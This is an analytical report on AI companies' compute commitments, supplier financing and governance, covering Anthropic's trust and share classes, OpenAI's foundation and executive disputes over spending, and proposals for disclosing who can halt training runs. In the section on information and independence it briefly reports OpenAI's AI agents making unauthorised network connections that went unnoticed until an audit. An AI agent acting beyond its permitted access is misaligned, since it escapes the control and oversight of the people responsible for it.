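Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, the prospectus's name for Musk's AI company, started much smaller than it is now. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put it at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Hindustan Times reports that, after further agreements, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic is firmly committed to only about three months of payments at a time, or $9.3 billion. The headline figure of $120.5 billion assumes that neither side cancels before 2029.

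SpaceX and Musk described the original deal differently. In its prospectus, SpaceX gave the monthly price through 2029 and said either party could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX had made no commitment lasting years and called the agreement a "180-day lease". SpaceX amended its prospectus to add that the parties could give notice only after three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant.

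Musk said the term was short because "we might need the compute back". If SpaceX took it back, Anthropic would have about three months to replace it, probably on the short-term market that had already pushed the company into a loss in the third quarter.

### Why the totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, $807 billion and $900.9 billion. The figures grew partly because Anthropic signed more contracts and partly because the reports counted different things.

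| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six suppliers over a decade, from the confidential prospectus |
| 26 October | $782 billion to $807 billion | Outside tallies of the deals in the public prospectus, including maximums and estimates |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
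| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

The amounts CNA reported in September add up to the first total: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and $20 billion for AMD. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up 80% of that sum, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

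The public prospectus a month later listed $53 billion more for Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and another $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, bringing the sum to $657 billion. Anthropic also estimates $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, from 2028. That brings the total to as much as $807 billion, the figure published by The New York Times and MarketWatch. Muppidi and Hirsch warn in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic can drop some of the contracts behind that figure but must pay for others.

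Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is larger, even though it excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments that have no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review. These payments are probably for the later TPUs and the AMD chips. Without them, and with Rijo's November figure of $121.3 billion for Google's minimum, the contracts in the table above come to about $644 billion. At least $257 billion of Anthropic's total must therefore come from other agreements.

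Site leases are the most likely explanation. Anthropic's payments run to 2045, but none of the contracts with a stated end date lasts beyond 2036, and the company has taken a 20-year lease on a campus in Kentucky. Adding the excluded payments would bring expected spending to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

Timing may also explain much of the gap between the two totals reported for the end of 2025, $55 billion and $417 billion. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report, dates the larger figure to early 2026, so that total could include contracts Anthropic signed after the year ended.

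### From commitments to expenses

Most of these sums are not yet in Anthropic's accounts, because the company records the expense as suppliers deliver the capacity. Its compute and infrastructure expense was 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Observer reports that the ratio was 48% in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Investors can learn little from these ratios about the far larger orders still to come.

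Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027, compared with a compute expense of about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI and Microsoft will cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery. To keep those five contracts at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $187 billion in annual revenue, about 2.3 times the annualised $81 billion that The Business Times reports for the end of October 2026.

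Analysts disagree about how risky this is. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic can easily pay if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its coding products is nearly saturated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again and thinks Anthropic will need even more compute than it has ordered. One quarter of slower growth during a capacity shortage is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

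Anthropic has tried to pass some of the risk to its customers by offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending commitments. Kahn reports that by June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is about 15% of what Anthropic owes under its own commitments in the year to September 2027.

### OpenAI's freedom to choose suppliers

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft long restricted where it could buy compute. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it first invested. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would replace this exclusivity, for new capacity, with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another supplier if Microsoft chose not to provide the capacity itself. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised, which left OpenAI free to place new orders anywhere. In the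 same agreement, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

OpenAI's chip deals vary in how firmly they bind the company. Its September 2025 deal with Nvidia, for at least 10 gigawatts, was a letter of intent, and its deal with Broadcom for another 10 gigawatts of custom chips was a term sheet. Such documents usually set out a plan and leave most obligations to a later contract. OpenAI signed a definitive agreement with AMD for 6 gigawatts, and in January 2026 it confirmed a $10 billion deal with the chipmaker Cerebras for 750 megawatts through 2028.

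OpenAI's announced gigawatts are hard to compare with Anthropic's commitments because some may never become orders, and because OpenAI expects partners to share the $500 billion cost of Stargate. The Nvidia deal changed within months. Nvidia first planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were deployed. By early 2026 it was reportedly moving towards a $30 billion stake that did not depend on deployment.

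### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Many of these suppliers also finance their customers. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the offering price and Alphabet's about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Neither stake carries voting rights. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching computing-capacity milestones. OpenAI can receive up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys AMD's chips.

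Broadcom's financing for Anthropic is the most closely tied to the supplier's own sales. Anthropic can pay part of the rent on Broadcom equipment by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. This would cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the holder may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

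Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales, a complaint that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* summarises in Anthropic's case. The arrangement can make demand look stronger than it would be if Anthropic had to raise the money elsewhere. If Anthropic failed, a supplier could lose its customer, its loan and the value of its shares at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, adds that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

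The amounts involved weaken the first complaint. Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, for a total of $77 billion. Anthropic has committed about $392 billion to the three companies. Even if it drew all the financing, about four-fifths of the money would have to come from its customers or other investors. Van Nieuwerburgh's concern remains, because a supplier that has guaranteed leases and ordered chips for one customer can lose far more than it has invested.

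Anthropic defends its cloud partnerships as a way to reach customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it argues that no company could easily build such a sales network alone. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, defends Broadcom's guarantee by arguing that Broadcom must offer it to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its customers. These are good commercial reasons for the deals, but they do not reduce the combined losses if AI revenue falls short of expectations.

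Anthropic acknowledges that relying on a few partners can create conflicts of interest, and says money from its listing could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of finance. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That is slightly more than its commitments require it to pay in the year to September 2027.

### Where a board can still change course

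Anthropic's first large choice comes in January 2027, when it can begin to give notice on part of its SpaceXAI capacity. At full delivery that capacity costs about $37 billion a year, more than a third of the $103 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest contracts. Cancelling would save a lot of cash quickly, but Anthropic would give up machines that are already running while keeping its orders for machines that haven't arrived. It could then be short of compute in 2027 and have too much later.

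Anthropic's board has much less freedom under the company's contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, because weak demand does not release Anthropic from any of them. The board can still decline to sign new contracts, and management can move machines between serving customers and research. Stopping a training run does not by itself reduce the bill, and the company loses money on any machines it cannot use for something else.

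A supplier may also agree to changes that the contract does not require. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more at listing than the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years, so the company might prefer a smaller or later order to a default. It could ask for something in return, such as more shares or a longer contract. Anthropic would find it harder to renegotiate with suppliers that have borrowed against its payments, because their lenders may also have to agree.

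## The formal powers of boards, trusts, founders and shareholders

Under US company law, the board of directors has the authority to decide which supply contracts a company signs and which models it trains, though contracts already signed limit what it can undo. The board appoints the chief executive, leaves most decisions to management and usually keeps the largest ones for itself. Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but they do not normally vote on compute contracts or training runs.

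Anyone outside the board who wants to change such a decision therefore has to replace the directors, or at least be able to threaten to. At Anthropic a trust can replace a majority of them, and at OpenAI a nonprofit foundation can replace them all. Founders hold this power at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX through shares with extra votes, while at Microsoft ordinary shareholders hold it. Companies seldom publish the amount above which a purchase needs the board's approval, so outsiders know less about which purchases reach the board than about who can replace its members.

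### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to vote. The table is based on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. General votes are open to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
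| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Alphabet | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

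The trustees fill four of the seven board seats. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the co-founders can decide even if every other shareholder disagrees. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. If there is no majority, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A holders' vote.

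The co-founders own about 1.3% of the company each, so four people with roughly 5% of the shares can decide most general votes. With one vote per share, they would have had little voting power after the listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei's stake is among the smallest of any founder-CEO to take a company public in recent decades.

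Some co-founders also run the work that the board oversees. According to Financial Express, Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Any decision to reject their plans would fall to a board that includes three directors they help choose.

The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible co-founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450 days begin, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about 18 months, though the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, written from the October prospectus, put it at about three years. Once the share is taken back, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders choose now. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three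 groups serving three-year terms, which would make replacing it slower.

### How the Trust could stop a purchase or a training run

When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they can act only through the board. They do not set strategy and cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

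If the trustees objected to a $50 billion lease, they would have to persuade or replace the four directors they appointed. Those four could outvote the other three, refuse the lease and, if Amodei persisted, dismiss him. But if management had already signed, the new directors would inherit the contract, and a training run might finish in the weeks it takes to find and brief them. The trustees' power is therefore better suited to changing who runs the company than to stopping a particular lease or training run.

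The trustees would also need to hear about the lease in time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the Trust's original design, describes a design in which the trustees receive advance notice of key board actions. A contract worth tens of billions of dollars might well count as a key action, but published accounts of the Trust do not mention compute contracts.

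So far the trustees have publicly used their power only to appoint directors. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that their appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave Trust-appointed directors a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston says this "kinda" fulfilled Anthropic's promise that the Trust would elect most of the board. No one has reported the trustees removing a director or their appointees refusing a compute purchase.

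### The power to overrule the Trust

The lawyers who designed the Trust also let a supermajority of stockholders change it, and the size of the required supermajority grew as the company's technology became more powerful. From November 2025, one way to change the Trust required 85% of the voting power and another required 75% of the founders' voting stock, according to an automatically checked entry in Longterm Wiki. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust.

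Critics thought this might leave the trustees with little real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

The new share classes changed who would have to agree. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The prospectus cover partly supports this, since it states that employees can vote on limited matters, but it does not list those matters. In September, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported a plan to give employees the deciding vote on certain questions. Neither the cover nor the article confirms that employees can vote on matters involving the Trust, so the claim rests on Mowshowitz's reading.

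The founders and employees could end the Trust's control of the board if their right to overrule the trustees includes rewriting or abolishing the Trust. If they can only reverse individual decisions, the trustees would remain free to act again. Should Mowshowitz be right that the power is broad, trustees who wanted to remove Amodei against the other founders' wishes would need enough employees to refuse to join the founders.

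### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's board found in 2023 that a formal power may have little practical effect. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, as they were entitled to do, but he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had voted against him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. But Anthropic's employees also own shares whose value depends on growth. If they can vote with the founders to overrule the Trust, they can use their votes to exert the kind of influence that OpenAI's staff had to exert by threatening to leave.

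OpenAI adopted its present structure when it reorganised in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation owned about 26% of the company after the reorganisation, but its control comes from a special class of shares and does not depend on the size of that stake.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation, on conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published that month. Under these conditions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

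The conditions give particular authority to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee oversees safety in the development and release of models, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release that OpenAI's own rules would allow. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend that board's meetings and see its papers. The two boards otherwise had nearly the same members in October 2025, so a Foundation director voting on whether to remove the company's directors would often have been voting on their own seat. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board.

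The committee's authority does not clearly extend to buying compute. A supply contract is a commercial decision, on which directors can weigh shareholders' returns as usual. The contract may still affect safety later, because a company that owes billions of dollars for machines has a strong reason to release the models it trains on them, and it would still owe the money if the committee halted a release. The committee's power to halt a training run is less certain than its power to halt a release, because the published terms cover development but mention only release as something it can halt.

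The Foundation could go further and replace the company's directors, but to stop a purchase it would have to do so before they approved it. No public account describes the Foundation removing a director over compute, or the committee halting a release that executives wanted.

The conditions could also change. One critic of the arrangement told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the conditions.

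### Founders and boards at the listed parents

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and he held about 61% of the votes in 2025. The directors have the legal power to refuse him a data centre, but he can replace any who do. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes in 2025, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, proposes the spending. Page and Brin can remove the directors who approve it, but they have to act together because neither has a majority alone.

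Founder-led companies often use supervoting shares to shield founders from short-term pressure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. These shares can also shield founders from complaints that prove well founded. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

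Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and controls it through a similar share structure, so he both sets xAI's plans and has the decisive vote on the directors who oversee them. He also controls part of Anthropic's compute supply, because Anthropic's trustees and founders have no vote on whether SpaceX cancels its contract with Anthropic.

Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling owner, so large investment funds have more influence there than at Meta. Shareholders elect the directors each year, and the board can refuse a budget or dismiss the chief executive. The funds still see only spending totals. A fund manager who dislikes Microsoft's capital spending can vote against directors or sell the shares, but cannot vote on how many machines go to a particular model.

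### What companies promise in writing

A board can have full legal authority and still play no defined part in safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%.

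The researchers found board-level oversight of risk at three companies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this criterion. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the safety policy and received reports on its models but had no committee to oversee risk. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

OpenAI earned its score by promising that the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and that the board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic did better on a separate criterion, oversight from outside the board, scoring 75% for the Trust, which receives reports on what a model can do and how the company has protected it. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. The reports cover models and do not help trustees judge whether the company has ordered too much computing capacity.

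Anthropic has since created a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The researchers would presumably raise Anthropic's score, but they were grading documents and warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. Google DeepMind, for instance, refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which discloses so little that readers can't tell from it what Alphabet's directors actually review.

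### A public map of who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish the missing information. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be answerable if they fail to act.

The first proposed document, a governance map, would name the person who can stop a large training run, a release or an AI agent, anyone who can override that person, and the body that must be told about an override. The company would also have to give the date the arrangement began, publish figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. Otherwise, under the proposal, that power counts as "a claim, not a fact". By this standard, the Anthropic trustees' power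 to remove directors is still untested.

The second document is a register of consequential decisions, which the company would fill in before acting. Each entry would record:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
- who made it
- whether the company could still stop or reverse it
- what happened afterwards

The proposed register would cover decisions to scale up as well as releases. The public would see a summary, and an independent supervisor would read the rest. If Anthropic also used the register for procurement, the entry for its $5 billion of short-term compute would show who forecast the shortage, who argued against paying the premium and who approved the purchase.

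In the proposal's later stages, the supervisor would gain a contractual power to halt training runs above a stated amount of compute, and legislation would eventually make the arrangement binding. The supervisor still could not block supply contracts, so even under the full scheme a board could commit the company to payments that make a later halt expensive.

The paper acknowledges that a map also shows outsiders whom to pressure. It discloses that three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea. Its evidence comes mostly from analogies with other fields, such as bank supervision, and nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI company. But publishing a map would cost little and not require a company to slow down, so a board could test it without waiting for competitors.

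### Information, independence and founder control

A board can refuse a plan only if it understands the plan, and most directors learn about compute from the executives who want to buy it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person making a decision knows more than the people they act for and may want something different. In their example, OpenAI engineers saw the company's AI agents making unauthorised network connections in May 2026, but nobody at the company understood the wider significance until an audit in July. Directors who meet a few times a year would probably find out even later, unless someone had a duty to tell them.

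Anthropic's board is also not fully independent of management. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the Trust elects most of its board, and so doesn't require it to have a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard. She also chairs the board that oversees her brother, the chief executive. The trustees can still choose their four directors without her, so the board keeps some of its independence.

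Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the prospectus as quoted by The Straits Times. On this view, the main threat comes from investors, because without the founders' control a hostile buyer could acquire enough shares to replace the directors with people who would cut safety work to raise profits. The seven founders understand the technology and have worked together for years. They can use the Class F share only by majority, so Amodei cannot act alone with it, whereas Musk can with his votes at SpaceX. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they personally gain from growth.

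The argument is strong when the threat is a hostile buyer but much weaker when the founders themselves want to build too fast, because the people with the best information would then be judging their own plans. The Trust is supposed to cover that case, so the reported power to overrule it is very important. Michael Hiltzik, the Los Angeles Times columnist, thinks it is unclear what would happen if trustees lost faith in the founders and tried to use their board majority.

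Hiltzik slightly overstates shareholders' weakness when he writes that they could do nothing if management failed. Delaware law lets holders of at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares sue its directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. At the offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Such a suit would be hard to win, because courts generally accept a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no personal interest in the outcome.

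Investors have more influence when a company needs their money, and Anthropic needs less of it since its listing. It raised roughly $79 billion in the initial sale and $26 billion in a private placement, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had then exercised their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which adds about $12 billion before fees. Together with the cash Anthropic held at the end of September, the proceeds come to roughly $249 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since. This is about three and a half times what its commitments require it to pay in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's directors could therefore delay a model for several months and still pay for the machines, even if the delay cost the company a large part of its revenue.

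## Disputes among executives, boards and founders over compute

Disagreements about compute usually stay private. The few that have become public through leaks, lawsuits and departures give some evidence of how formal powers work when the people who hold them disagree. In the most fully documented recent case, OpenAI's finance chief reportedly doubted in early 2026 that the company could pay for everything its chief executive wanted to buy.

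### Friar's doubts about OpenAI's contracts

Altman spent much of 2025 signing supply deals that left OpenAI with about $600 billion in future spending commitments, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Friar and the board supported this strategy at first, but then ChatGPT's growth slowed. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and ChatGPT's annual revenue target, as Google's Gemini took market share. In early 2026 it also missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses.

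Unnamed sources told the Journal that Friar had warned other executives that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Directors examined the data-centre deals more closely and questioned Altman's efforts to get even more computing power. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, but some of the money depended on agreements with partners, and the company expected to spend it all within three years even if it met ambitious revenue targets.

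Altman argued that a shortage of compute was the biggest limit on OpenAI's growth. Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* gives this some support, quoting a report in The Information that OpenAI's margins were lower in 2025 because it had to buy expensive compute at the last minute. This does not contradict Friar's reported worry, since OpenAI could have ordered too little compute for 2025 and too much for 2029.

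Altman and Friar also disagreed about when OpenAI should list on the stock market. Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, although OpenAI expected to spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* (2026), which cites The Information's report of 5 April. Friar told executives and directors that OpenAI's internal controls did not yet meet public-company standards. This disagreement was connected to the one over compute, because a listing could raise money for the contracts but would also require OpenAI to disclose them.

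Friar had less formal influence than most finance chiefs. Since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, according to *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (Nusca, 2026). Altman kept control of compute when he handed Simo much of the rest of the company, according to *The power shift inside OpenAI*. Any objection from Friar therefore officially went through Simo, whose products needed the compute. Friar could still speak to directors, and according to the Journal she did.

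The Information also reported that Altman had left her out of some conversations with investors and meetings about important financial decisions. One was a meeting with a major investor about buying servers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026). The Information called her absence "notable and awkward" because she had taken part in an earlier conversation about the same subject.

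### What the joint denials leave open

Altman and Friar responded jointly to both reports. In their first statement, they said they had "both been directly involved in every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. If that is true, Friar took part in those decisions, though she could still have missed a meeting with an investor. In their second, they called any suggestion of a division "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". They could agree on that and still disagree about how much OpenAI could afford. They did not say in either statement whether Friar had doubted that OpenAI could pay.

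Both executives had good reason to appear united before a listing, and the unnamed sources may have taken a side in the dispute. Notebookcheck notes that Reuters could not verify The Information's report. OpenAI had also just given Friar more responsibility. When Simo went on medical leave at the start of April, Friar, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the revenue chief Denise Dresser divided the oversight of business and operations among themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Friar's larger role is some evidence that Altman did not want to sideline her, although it gave her no new authority over compute.

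The missed targets are the best-supported part of the story. Friar told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), that OpenAI was beating its plan "at the highest level", but she declined to claim that it had hit every target. Perez (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, reports that in November Brockman called the first two quarters of 2026 "pretty rough" and admitted that OpenAI "wasn't even in the conversation" about coding agents. The claim that Friar was excluded from meetings still rests on unnamed sources.

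### Whom events have favoured

OpenAI's timetable for going public ended up close to the one Friar wanted. The company filed confidentially in June, and by the end of that month it was considering a delay to 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She called the listing "another fundraise", in remarks that CNBC obtained from two people (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

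Friar's argument about controls may have persuaded him to delay, but valuation and worries about AI safety were also reasons to wait. Confusion over revenue in the autumn suggests her concern about controls was reasonable. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). An article on the Russian site iXBT, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), dates the $50 billion figure to September, so it is unclear what OpenAI told investors and when. A public company would have to settle such questions in its filings.

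Altman got his way on compute. OpenAI's spending target rose between February and July, and in August the company agreed to lease a site in Ohio designed for up to 8 gigawatts, with the first phase due in 2028. Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reports that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in the site's developer, SB Energy, and providing guarantees. Directors had asked questions in the spring, but no one has reported that they turned down a deal.

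Demand has recovered as well. Annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% in July alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). Total revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second. OpenAI also told investors that its roughly 100 million paying ChatGPT customers were 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, so the company reached its target of a billion several months late.

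But spending grew too. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's sources, as reported by Reuters in *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, so it must expect about $35 billion in 2026. That is almost exactly what its July plan assumed, so revenue does not explain the increase in expected cash burn.

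The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI expected to burn another $85 billion in 2028. The three years together come to:

$45 billion + $40 billion + $85 billion = $170 billion

That is $48 billion more than OpenAI raised in March. The comparison is rough, because it ignores the cash OpenAI already had and because the 2028 projection may have changed. Still, the company needs more money from investors before its largest contracts fall due. It was close to completing a round in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation, so investors are evidently still willing to invest.

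An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the company could spend less on training if necessary. Training less would save little on machines that OpenAI must pay rent on whether or not it uses them.

Most reports put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, but the Financial Times reported $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The lower figure matches OpenAI's "adjusted" margin of −109%, so the higher figure probably includes costs that the adjustment removes.

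Altman has so far been right that demand would return. But Friar's reported warning was conditional, and one quarter of strong growth does not show that OpenAI can pay for capacity arriving in 2028. Her influence is hard to judge from outside. She kept her job while many colleagues left, and Simo's departure in July ended the unusual reporting line.

Brockman gained the most authority. He already oversaw the scaling of OpenAI's computing capacity when he took over the ChatGPT business from Simo in July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that in August he told Dresser, eight months into her job, that her time at OpenAI was ending. The former operating chief, Brad Lightcap, left the same week. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*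 (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders, while Simo left because of illness.

None of these exits appears to have been about compute contracts. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reports in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) that three leaders of the Stargate project, including Peter Hoeschele, did leave for Meta, but their reasons are not public. As a result of the exits, the executive who had long argued for more compute now also runs the products that use much of it.

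### Musk and the plan for a for-profit OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had a much larger quarrel about paying for compute in 2017, when the organisation was still only a charity. Its tax return for that year lists $7.9 million of spending on cloud computing, which was about a quarter of its expenses but tiny by present standards. Its leaders had concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year to compete with Google, and that donors would not give that much.

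Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever broadly agreed on creating a for-profit company to raise the money, but they disagreed about who would control it. According to emails that OpenAI published and that became exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive job. Altman also wanted to be chief executive. Musk had a strong bargaining position because he was the main donor.

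In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for OpenAI's research. The others refused, and he left the board that February. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

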